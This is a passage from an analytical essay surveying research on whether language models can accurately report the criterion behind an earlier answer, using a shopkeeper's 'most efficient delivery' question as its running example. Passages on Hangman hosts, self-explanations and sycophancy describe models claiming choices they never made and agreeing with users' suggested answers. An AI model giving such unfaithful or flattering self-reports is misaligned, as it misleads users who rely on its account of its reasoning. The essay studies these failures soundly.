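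Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in work by Ji-An and colleagues. In that work, models received sentences with labels based on measurements of the models' own internal activity, then had to label new sentences. A simple classifier that used only the raw input did about as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the data so that a sentence's meaning no longer predicted its label, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. The models had probably been classifying sentences by topic or wording, without needing to use the internal activity that the labels described.

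Part of Lindsey's finding survives the first criticism. When he injected a concept, the text contained nothing unusual, so the models could only have detected it through their internal states. Singh and colleagues, who couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, accept that this design tests for privileged access. But they hold that introspection in the strong sense also requires a separate process that represents the network's own processing. The shopkeeper needs neither that process nor the lasting subject that Zakharova asks for.

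The second criticism is harder to answer in the parcel case. The reply "lowest cost per parcel" fails here for the same reason it fails Li's test, even if the chatbot's cached states contain the true criterion.

### Which states a model can put into words

Some of the information in a network may be easier to report than the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues described a small set of internal patterns that Claude can readily turn into words. They found these patterns by calculating, across a thousand texts, how a small change to an internal state affects the chance that the model will say a particular word, now or later. They call the states made up of a few such patterns the J-space.

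Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), written for general readers, compares the J-space to the small part of human thought that people can describe, which includes a plan for where to go shopping but not the processing that adjusts their posture.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the network's pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. When they swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part had this result in only 5 per cent. A network can therefore hold a lot of information about a concept in a form that hardly affects its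 answers about that concept.

Other results are more encouraging for the shopkeeper. To say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the model must first work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 such prompts. When the model had to decide whether to repeat an earlier choice or switch, swapping the patterns for the two strategies reversed its decision. If Claude chose the van through an unspoken step such as "cheapest", that step could have been in a form Claude can also report.

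But the model doesn't always use that form. Claude can continue a text with lines of a regular length without any number appearing in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where Claude broke the lines when it was continuing the text. Claude used different internal patterns to report the line length and to break the lines. If "van" was an automatic choice, perhaps because vans and parcels often appear together, a report could go wrong in the same way.

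The shopkeeper asks about the word only after the chatbot has used it, and the network may not have formed a reportable label for its criterion by then. In one of the team's tests, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It always supplied a suitable word, but "adjective" entered the J-space only when a question before the passage had asked for the part of speech. A late question can't change the states already computed over the table. If the network compared costs without forming a reportable label such as "cheapest", it has to form one while it processes the follow-up question. It might use the cached results of the comparison, which would count as reading back the criterion, or the visible prices, which would be the guess that the first view describes.

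### From an injected word to a criterion

Reporting the sense of "efficient" is harder than detecting an injected concept. "Bread" did not belong in Lindsey's sentences, so its presence in the states was a reliable sign of tampering. Cost, energy and time all appear in the parcel table, so the network will have some representation of each, whichever one decided the answer. Finding "cost" in the cached states would therefore show little more than that the table has a cost column. To report what it meant, the chatbot has to identify which of the three made "van" more likely than "bike" or "courier".

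A criterion is also more complicated than a single concept. "Efficient" might have meant the lowest price, or a low price with some allowance for speed. To report the second meaning accurately, the model would have to recover both factors and roughly how much each counted. Lindsey leaves open whether models can recognise whole statements or preferences in their states, rather than single concepts.

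A direct test would keep the table and the word "van" and change only the internal states that carry the criterion, for instance to favour low energy use over low cost. If the model then said that "efficient" had meant saving energy, its stated definition would depend on the stored criterion. A second check would test whether the same change made the model choose the bike when it was free to answer again. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words is close to the first half of this test, but Lindsey asked Claude only whether it had meant to say a word, not what the word had meant.

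## The view that there was no single meaning to recover

The first two views differ on whether a chatbot can reach its earlier meaning, but both usually assume that it had one. The question "Where did you park?" has no correct answer if the person came by train. Likewise, "What did you mean by 'efficient'?" has no correct answer if no criterion lay behind the answer "the van". Philosophers call the assumption behind such a question a presupposition. When the presupposition is false, the right reply is to reject the question, but a chatbot that has learned to be helpful may well supply a definition anyway.

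### A secret word that nobody chose

In the game Hangman, a host thinks of a secret word and a player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, made language models act as the host. After four turns they split the conversation into branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A host with a real secret would say yes to the word it revealed and no to the rest.

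Four open models passed this test in 2 to 12 per cent of games when they saw only the visible conversation, and in 82 to 98 per cent when they could keep their written reasoning from turn to turn. In some failed games the model said yes to several words, and in others it denied every word, including the one it revealed in another branch. When asked "What is your word?", the model answered fluently even though it had never settled on one.

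Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a host with access only to the public text can't keep a secret consistently. The proof assumes that the secret could have been different while the conversation stayed the same. That may not be true of a criterion for "efficient", because the network could work it out from the table and would get the same one whenever it processed the same text. Models will evidently answer questions about choices they never made, but whether that happened with the van depends on how the answer came about.

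### Four ways to arrive at "the van"

At least four different things could have happened:

- **A fixed criterion.** The model compared costs, and would do so on every run.
- **A stable weighting.** The model counted both cost and time. If an hour is worth 6 euros, the van comes to 5.00 euros, the courier to 6.20 and the bike to 6.60.
- **A different criterion on each run.** The model went by cost this time, but might go by energy the next time and pick the bike.
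- **No criterion.** The model named the first row of the table, or wrote "van" because the word often appears near "parcel".

The shopkeeper sees the same answer in all four cases, but the follow-up question should get a different reply in each. With a fixed criterion, "lowest cost" is correct. With a weighting, the implicit definition has two parts, and "lowest cost" gives only one of them. If the criterion varies, "lowest cost" is true of this conversation but a poor guide to the next. In the last case, the follow-up question rests on a false presupposition.

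The third possibility depends on chance, which affects the output only when the program draws a token. If the model writes out its reasoning first, an early draw might produce "cheapest" or "greenest", and the rest of the reasoning may follow from that word. If the model answers at once, chance can affect almost nothing except the answer itself.

Suppose the network gives "van" a probability of 70 per cent, "bike" 20 and "courier" 10. Cost, energy and time may each have influenced the single calculation that produced all three figures, much as several paths contributed when Claude added 36 and 59. Randomly drawing "van" doesn't turn that mixture of influences into a decision about cost. This is a good reason to doubt that "efficient" had a *single* meaning, though the mixture could still count as an implicit definition.

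Habit alone is a weaker reason. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Testing*, gave six models 49 names, such as Apple and Jaguar, that can refer to a company or to something else. The models tended to prefer the more popular reading, judged by popularity on Wikipedia, a proxy for how often it appeared in their training data. They answered 85.4 per cent of questions correctly when the question called for the preferred reading, and 74.5 per cent when it called for the other.

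A model may have such a default without having chosen it deliberately. If it takes "Jaguar" to mean the animal and gives its running speed, it has still used the name in a definite sense. Likewise, if "efficient" meant cheap to the chatbot, the shopkeeper's question has a true answer, even if the only reason for that meaning was that people who write about deliveries usually care about price.

### Plus and quus

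A longer record of answers would narrow the possibilities without ever reducing them to one. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point about human speakers in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 plus 57. The answer seems obvious, but every sum the person has done so far also fits another function, "quus":

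$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer is 125 if the person meant plus and 5 if they meant quus. Doing more sums only moves the point at which the two functions could diverge, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of answers but differ beyond it. Likewise, the shopkeeper's table perfectly fits a rule in which "efficient" means cheapest when every price is below 57 euros and quickest otherwise.

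In the version of Kripke's sceptical argument that *Machines of Meaning* (2024) gives, there seems to be no fact about whether a person meant plus or quus. This is a more radical claim than that we lack the evidence to tell. If it is right, the shopkeeper has no single meaning to report either, and the argument gives no special reason to distrust chatbots.

One reply appeals to dispositions. On this view, a speaker who would have said 125 if asked meant plus, even though nobody asked. The shopkeeper can check this more easily with a model than with a person, by giving the model a new table in a fresh conversation. Kripke objected that a speaker's dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they determine what the speaker would say but not what it would be correct to say.

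That last objection matters less here, because the implicit definition is whatever the answer actually depended on. Mistakes are harder to account for. If the chatbot picks the second-cheapest option in one table out of twenty, it may have slipped or may be following some other rule, and we can't tell which from a list of its choices.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* concludes that past use can explain why a model behaves well on familiar material, but doesn't by itself justify expecting a word to keep its meaning on very different material. That is a fair point about guarantees, but a trained network is more than a record of past uses. It assigns probabilities to possible answers for any table that fits in its context window, so it has dispositions about prices above 57 euros whether or not anyone has tested them.

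Another reply is that a word's meaning depends on how a community uses it. Other people would correct a child who said that 68 plus 57 is 5, so the meaning of "plus" doesn't depend on one person's history. Common usage also rules out the 57-euro rule, because nobody uses "efficient" that way. It is much less help in deciding between cost, energy and time, since competent speakers use the word for all three. It also determines only what the word means in English. A model that picked the first row of the table would still have answered in ordinary English, but without applying any criterion of efficiency.

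### Number sequences with two rules

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that resembles the quus problem. The sequence 7, 11, 15 fits the rule "multiply by 4 and add 3", which gives 19 next. It also fits "multiply by 3, then set the last two binary digits to 1", which gives another 15. The researchers asked OpenAI models to continue sequences like this and, in a separate conversation, to state the rule behind them. The prompt listed the possible rules. They then checked whether the stated rule produced the number the model had given.

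| Model | Rule and number agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The models tended to favor the same rule in both conversations, so they were clearly not picking a valid one at random each time. They couldn't have been recalling an earlier choice, because the second conversation didn't contain the first. The team also had the models take the most likely token at every step, which hides most of the variation an ordinary user would see.

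The models judged their own consistency badly. The two weaker ones tended to rate a rule and a number as consistent when they weren't, while GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, underestimated its own consistency.

Bartsch and colleagues could read the token probabilities of only one model, text-davinci-003. When it continued a sequence, it almost always gave the valid numbers it didn't choose more probability than any wrong number. They take this as evidence that even a consistent model computes several answers internally, but they couldn't rule out that some of those numbers were common in the training text. When the model had to choose between rules, the valid alternatives were more probable than any wrong one at most 30 per cent of the time. So the model may have had several candidate numbers without having worked out a rule for each.

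All three models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest later work is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

These puzzles also have rival rules. In one, the position of a grey square in each row of a three-by-three grid decides the row's colour, but a broader rule that divides rows of any width into three regions fits the examples equally well. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on broader versions of the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3 per cent. They don't blame the models, since the examples gave little reason to infer the broader rules.

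### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) examine "ambiguity collapse", in which a model gives a single resolution to a term that has several legitimate readings. They use "ambiguity" to include vagueness.

One of their cases is an American insurance dispute that turned on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The word might mean making land look attractive, maintaining its plants or altering the surroundings more generally. The judge, Kevin Newsom, asked a chatbot about the word's ordinary meaning. The chatbot said without qualification that the installation was landscaping and gave a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

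The answer "the van" also fits the definition, because it picks one reading of "efficient" without mentioning the others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry mainly about how such answers affect people. A manager who asks which applicant is the most "qualified" gets a name, and may never consider whether the job calls for productivity, leadership or getting on with the team. That worry is reasonable whatever went on inside the model, so we can't use it to work out how many meanings were there.

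The word "collapse" suggests that several readings were present and one was selected. The 70, 20 and 10 per cent split would be an example. But a model with only the cost reading would print the same answer, so a single output isn't good evidence of either one internal meaning or several. Given the conflicting answers about the trampoline, the model evidently had no single reading of "landscaping" that it applied in every conversation. It could still have had a definite reading each time, if the wording of the prompt determined which one.

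### Asking the same question again

The shopkeeper can test for stability by sending the original message in, say, 100 new conversations and counting the answers. If all 100 are "the van", the answer is stable. If the chance of a different answer were above 3 per cent, the probability of getting 100 identical answers would be below 5 per cent. Ten identical answers are much weaker evidence, because by the same standard the chance of a different answer could be as high as 26 per cent.

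If the answers vary, one number can summarise how much. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, use the "effective support size", where $p_i$ is the share of each answer:

$$k = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

It is 1 when every answer is the same and 3 when three answers are equally common. A split of 70, 20 and 10 percent gives about 2.2.

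Getting the same answer every time doesn't show which criterion the chatbot used. If it says "the van" a hundred times, it could be choosing the lowest cost, applying a fixed weighting of cost and time, or habitually naming the first row, and the shopkeeper would have to change the table to tell these apart. The consistency could also come from the software's settings. If the software always takes the likeliest token, a model that is split 55 to 45 between the van and the bike will say "the van" every time.

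Varied answers are just as hard to interpret. The model may have used different criteria on different runs, or used a single weighting that scored the options about equally, so that chance decided which one it chose. The exact share of runs that gave each answer is also not very reliable, because Zucchet and colleagues find that networks learn a distribution over next tokens less accurately the more spread out it is.

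Similar totals can also hide instability. GPT-5.4 passed all five of Beger and colleagues' tests on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. A shopkeeper who tries the chatbot on many tables should therefore compare the answers table by table.

Rewording the question is a tougher test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts conflict, the system treats the case as borderline and passes it to a person. If the chatbot picks the van when asked for "the most efficient delivery" and the bike when asked for "the delivery that is most efficient", the shopkeeper has good reason to stop asking what the word meant and specify a criterion.

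These new runs can't show what happened in the original conversation. They measure how the model tends to answer, and a model that usually reasons about energy may have reasoned about cost in the conversation the shopkeeper cares about.

The shopkeeper could test the follow-up reply with the branching method from Hangman, asking in separate copies of the original conversation, "Did you mean the cheapest?", "Did you mean the one that uses least energy?" and "Did you mean the quickest?" If the chatbot says yes to all three, its replies aren't reports of a single criterion. It may still have had one and just agreed with whatever the shopkeeper suggested.

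## Why the reply drifts to a dictionary definition

When the shopkeeper asked what "efficient" meant, the chatbot replied "the most output for the least waste". None of the three views explains why the reply was so general. A chatbot that was only guessing could have guessed "lowest cost" from the table. One that could read back its criterion could have named it, and one that never had a criterion could have said so. At least four other things might explain the reply:

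1. "What did you mean by 'efficient'?" can pass for a question about the English word.
2. In the text that models learn from, general definitions often follow questions about what a word means.
3. A general definition is safe, because it contradicts nothing the chatbot has already said.
4. A network may define a word and apply it in partly separate ways, so that the criterion behind "the van" has little effect on the definition.

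No published experiment seems to measure this drift in replies to follow-up questions, and nobody knows how often it happens. The evidence for each cause comes from research on other questions. Several causes could contribute to one reply, and any account of how much each contributes is an inference.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could take many conversations like the shopkeeper's and end one copy of each with "What did you mean by 'efficient'?" and another with "What does 'efficient' mean?", then count how many replies to each question fit every option in the table equally well. If the replies to both were equally general, the models would probably be treating the two questions as the same.

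### Label, dictionary and stipulated definitions

Social scientists who use language models to find protests in news reports face a similar problem. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish three ways to tell a model what to look for. A researcher can give it the bare label, a dictionary entry or a stipulated definition written for the study. The same three levels exist for "efficient":

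| Level | "Protest" | "Efficient" |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Is this a protest?" | "Which delivery is the most efficient?" |
| Dictionary | "A public (often organized) manifestation of dissent" | The most output for the least waste |
| Stipulated | A public, in-person demonstration by at least three people who are not violent | Lowest cost per parcel |

Stipulated definitions of the same word can differ a lot. Halterman and Keith compared how "protest" is defined in four codebooks, the written instructions people follow when labeling texts. One requires "a large number" of protesters, another requires three, and a third sets no minimum. One excludes violence by protesters and two include it. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows can therefore be a protest under one codebook and not under another. Neither codebook is wrong, because each serves a different purpose. Looking up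 "protest" in a dictionary can't settle whether the window-smashing counts.

Human annotators who receive only a label tend to ask questions, such as whether labour strikes count. Language models can produce plausible labels without signalling any ambiguity, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". They suggest that prompts asking only for a label may give the model little opportunity to flag the ambiguity. They illustrate the problem with published research but don't measure how often it occurs.

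The shopkeeper's first message also contained only a label, and the chatbot could answer "the van" without stating a narrower definition. So when the follow-up question arrived, the visible conversation contained no definition for the chatbot to repeat. It would have had to work one out, whereas it could produce a dictionary definition from its training alone.

### Two readings of the question

A language learner who asks "What did you mean by 'efficient'?" may want to know what the word means, while the shopkeeper already knows the word and wants the criterion the chatbot used. The chatbot has to use the rest of the conversation to tell these cases apart. If it mistakes the shopkeeper's question for the learner's, it gives a dictionary definition and leaves out the criterion.

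Small changes in the wording of a prompt can have a large effect on the definitions that models give. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define words with several meanings, such as "bat". They counted a reply as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others or asked for the context. When they asked for "the definition", between 69 and 84 per cent of replies were complete, depending on the model. This fell to between 22 and 44 per cent when they asked for a definition "in simple language", and to between 1 and 16 per cent when they asked for an explanation "like I am 5 years old".

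Adding a reminder that some words have more than one meaning raised Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete replies to the child's version by 51 percentage points. The same reminder lowered GPT-4o mini's share by 17 points when the request was for an ordinary definition, so no wording reliably helps every model.

Ellinger and colleagues presented each word without context, so they didn't test whether a model can tell which reading a user intends. Their idea of a complete reply also wouldn't help much with the parcels. "Bat" has separate dictionary entries for the animal and the sports equipment, but cost, energy and time usually fall under a single entry for "efficient", so a chatbot could list every sense in the dictionary without telling the shopkeeper which resource it meant.

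The question's ambiguity is therefore a plausible cause, with modest indirect support. The definitions models give clearly depend on how people ask, but nobody has shown that models misinterpret this question as a request to define the word.

### The pull of the usual meaning

The argument from training text depends partly on this ambiguity. Dictionaries, textbooks and websites contain many answers to "What does this word mean?", most of them general. But "What did you mean by that?" is also common in interviews, novels and online arguments, where the speaker usually replies with a clarification. Training text favours a dictionary definition only if the network treats the shopkeeper's question as more like the first question than the second. Researchers could look for both patterns in an open model's training data, but the studies below measure only what models produce.

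In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a task that psychologists had given to people. In one experiment, each model listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. All the models relied more than people did on words associated with the noun, and mentioned emotions and inner states less. The researchers measured how closely each model's mix of properties followed people's from one noun to the next. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97.

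The gap was much smaller when the researchers named the dimensions. Asked to rate how strongly words related to such things as emotion, colour or time, the best model reached a correlation of about 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. The models evidently had information that they left out of their free descriptions. Similarly, a chatbot might not mention cost when asked what it meant by "efficient", but discuss it at length when asked about it directly. However, Chlapanis and colleagues studied what words bring to mind in general, and a chatbot could get better at describing that without getting better at reporting how it had just used a word.

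Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, come closer to the shopkeeper's problem. They studied documents that give familiar words special meanings, such as a contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in an appendix. Models that hadn't seen the special definition tended to use the usual meaning. In one set of questions, models made more errors on familiar words with new meanings than on invented words. DeepSeek V4 Flash made errors on 44 per cent of the questions about familiar words and 25 per cent of those about invented words. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 37 and 13 per cent.

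Wu and Xiao also had DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own explanation of each term, without seeing the source, and answer with that explanation to hand:

| Definition supplied with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| The model's own explanation | 70.8% |
| The source's definition | 96.6% |

The model's own explanation corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. This shows that a definition drawn from general knowledge can tell a reader little about a special use. On the redefined words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These figures depend on answer keys that a model drafted, although two other models both agreed with 18 of the 20 synthetic keys that the team checked.

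In that experiment, nothing the model could read contained the special meaning. In the parcel conversation, the network's cached states may still hold traces of its criterion. Wu and Xiao therefore show how strongly the usual meaning influences a model when no competing meaning is available, but not whether it also overrides a stored criterion.

A new definition in the prompt can override a word's usual meaning, but more reliably in some models than in others. When the prompt gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra followed it on 99.8 per cent of items and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63 per cent. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) also found that defining a word doesn't make it as usable as a familiar one. He gave four models the same 500 problems about family relations, once in ordinary words and once in invented words with explicit definitions. Accuracy was 5.4 to 35.6 percentage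 points higher with the ordinary words, though giving the models more room to reason could substantially reduce the gap.

There is good evidence that models lean towards usual meanings, but it is still a guess that this explains a general reply to the shopkeeper's question.

### A definition that contradicts nothing

If the chatbot recommends the bike tomorrow, a general definition like "the most output for the least waste" would still fit that recommendation, but "lowest cost per parcel" would look like a mistake. Training that penalises visible contradictions could therefore favour general definitions, even if nothing in the model amounts to caution.

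Training on preferences can change how a model defines words. Ellinger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 116 pairs of replies, with the more complete definition in each pair marked as better. On words outside the training set, the share of complete replies rose by 11 percentage points for ordinary definitions and 26 points for definitions in simple language. If so few examples can make definitions more complete, a much larger set of human ratings could presumably make them vaguer.

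Real ratings may not do so. A person comparing the two replies to the shopkeeper might well prefer "lowest cost per parcel", because it answers the question. It is also safe here, since the van is the cheapest. Safety is a better explanation when no simple criterion fits the answer. If the chatbot had chosen a firm that was not the cheapest, the quickest or the lowest in energy use out of fifty, any single criterion would conflict with the table, and a general definition would avoid the problem. Of the four causes, this one has the least evidence.

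### Defining a word and applying it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same is true of language models. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and acknowledges this when asked.

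The study treats an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that says, for every relevant text $x$, whether it is valid (1) or not (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions $S$, called a keystone, can therefore be enough to show that a person has understood. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of legend, if it passes those questions without having the correct interpretation:

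$$f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but} \quad f \neq f^*$$

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly:

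| Task | Example | Failure rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generating | Constructing a game with a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing | Completing a haiku with a missing part | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing would be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 means chance performance. The models therefore misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. The other two figures are ordinary error rates of 40 per cent.

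Failure rates varied widely around these averages. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory example they had to generate, while no model failed more than 27 per cent of the generating tasks on psychological biases. Each of these results is based on about ten examples at most.

A separate test checked whether the models were consistent with themselves. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged in a new query whether their own text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, the overall incoherence score was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. The last two write out their reasoning first, so models that do this may be much less likely to use a word inconsistently.

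The researchers also ran an automated test in which models graded their own answers to new questions about a concept. The failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale, which they consider a lower bound. Reasoning did not bring the same advantage here, since o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66 and GPT-4o's was 0.46.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study's assumption about people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the study for having no human scores to compare with the models'. The examples for psychological biases came from 40 Reddit posts that hired experts had labelled. The post objects that doubling the error rates makes the results look worse, but the post also halves the generating and editing rates, which the researchers had never doubled. It still accepts the study as some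 evidence that models generalise badly.

The most serious of these problems is the lack of a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't measure how often people make them. The study can show that models often define a concept correctly and then misuse it, but not that only models do this.

The models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer ones. The puzzle experiments by Beger and colleagues, in which newer models often contradicted their own rules, suggest that the gap hasn't closed. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found problems with definitions too, in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They showed five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, thousands of definitions from an international standard,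 along with versions they had altered by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. Most of the models caught the altered versions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes inventing faults. Opus 4.6, by contrast, was too lenient and often accepted definitions after noticing something wrong with them. Newer models can therefore be poor judges of definitions, but the researchers didn't test whether the models apply the terms correctly.

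The parcel case differs from all of these because "efficient" has no single correct definition. A haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables, so a poem with 5, 8 and 5 is a mistake. But "the most output for the least waste" is a good definition of "efficient", and calling the van efficient is a good use of the word. A test like this could not count either as an error, yet the definition may have had nothing to do with the chatbot's choice.

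The order of events is also different, because the chatbot applied the word before defining it. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) studied how well models go from examples to a definition. It gave four open models 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial concept, such as one that requires certain attributes to be low or medium. The examples were enough to rule out every other concept of the kind allowed. The models often labelled new cases accurately but did badly when they had to state the concept.

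However, the models tended to err by adding attributes that played no part and allowing too many levels for those that did, not by being vague. In the parcel example, this would be like defining "efficient" as "cheap, quick and sparing with energy" when only cost had counted. A model that uses a criterion it can't state accurately can therefore include too much in its definition as well as too little.

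The evidence for this gap is stronger than for any of the other three causes, but the gap would explain only why nothing prevents a dictionary definition, not why the reply takes that form. If the definition drew on the same internal results as the choice, the criterion would tend to show up in it. When the two draw on different results, as when Claude used different internal patterns to report a line length and to break the lines, there is little to keep the reply from giving the word's usual meaning.

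### How wording changes a self-report

A model's account of itself can also change with words that have no bearing on the facts. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a different reason each time. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as outputs and makes no claim about feelings.

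The models could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete, and the task remained impossible. Even so, the next rating after a model used it was 1.17 points lower on average, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini.

The models chose when to use the tool, so they might have used it when their ratings had peaked and were about to fall anyway. To check for this, Szeider gave the models a neutral tool in other runs, which reported the system's status. Ratings fell much less after its use, by 0.57 points for Grok and not at all for Opus. In further runs, pairing the soothing description with a neutral reply lowered ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the full version did, so the description alone was enough to produce the effect.

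Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress. Ratings still fell significantly for Gemini and Grok. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

The models may have produced ratings that suited the story without any matching change in their processing. Or the description may have changed something in their processing, which the ratings then accurately reflected, as when a patient feels less pain after taking a sugar pill. Szeider's data are consistent with both explanations.

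The second reading can't apply to the shopkeeper's question, because the chatbot had already answered "the van" and no later wording can change what that answer depended on. If one version of the follow-up question gets the reply "only cost mattered" and another gets "only time mattered", at least one reply is false. Szeider's experiment gives some reason to expect such shifts, because it found that irrelevant words can alter a self-report even in fairly recent models. It is weaker evidence about how large the shifts would be, because the models were rating strain and had no table of prices to constrain their answers.

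### Suggesting the answer

A shopkeeper who gets a useless general reply may ask a more pointed question, such as "Did you mean the cheapest?" That makes a specific reply likely, but it also supplies the answer. Models tend to be sycophantic, going along with what a user seems to believe or want. Szeider cites 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues on models that agree with false statements users imply they believe. He also cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that sycophancy can increase with a model's capability and with training on human feedback.

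Liu and colleagues found more recent evidence of something similar. When they told the models which attributes mattered and which levels counted, the models stated the whole concept correctly much more often. Much of that improvement disappeared when they added one plausible but wrong level for each relevant attribute, even though the labelled examples in the same prompt were enough to rule out the wrong levels.

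This applies to definitions better than Szeider's ratings do, because the models had to put a criterion into words and a false hint misled them. But the hint was part of the task's specification, and there is more reason to rely on a specification than on a customer's guess. The criterion also came from examples in the prompt rather than from a choice the model had made. In the experiment closest to the shopkeeper's situation, researchers would suggest to a model a wrong criterion for an earlier answer whose real criterion they knew.

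Without such an experiment, a "yes" to "Did you mean the cheapest?" is weak evidence of what the chatbot meant, even though it is probably true in the parcel case. Offering cost, energy and time together would avoid favouring one of them, but it would still suggest that the answer is on the list. A chatbot that picked the van because it came first in the table would have to reject all three.

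## Whether a stated reason predicts the model's other answers

The shopkeeper can use a stated definition to predict the chatbot's other answers. If "efficient" meant lowest cost per parcel, the chatbot should switch to the bike when the van's price rises to 3.00 euros and nothing else changes. If it keeps choosing the van, price alone probably didn't decide the first answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure of faithfulness on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

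### Scoring an explanation

The test uses two models. One gives the answers and explanations, and the other, the predictor, tries to guess the first model's answers.

1. The first model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The predictor reads the question and the answer, but not the explanation. It guesses how the first model will answer a second, similar question.
3. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in front of it.
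4. The first model answers the second question, which settles whether each guess was right.

Over many pairs of questions, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations. The score is the "normalized simulatability gain", or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

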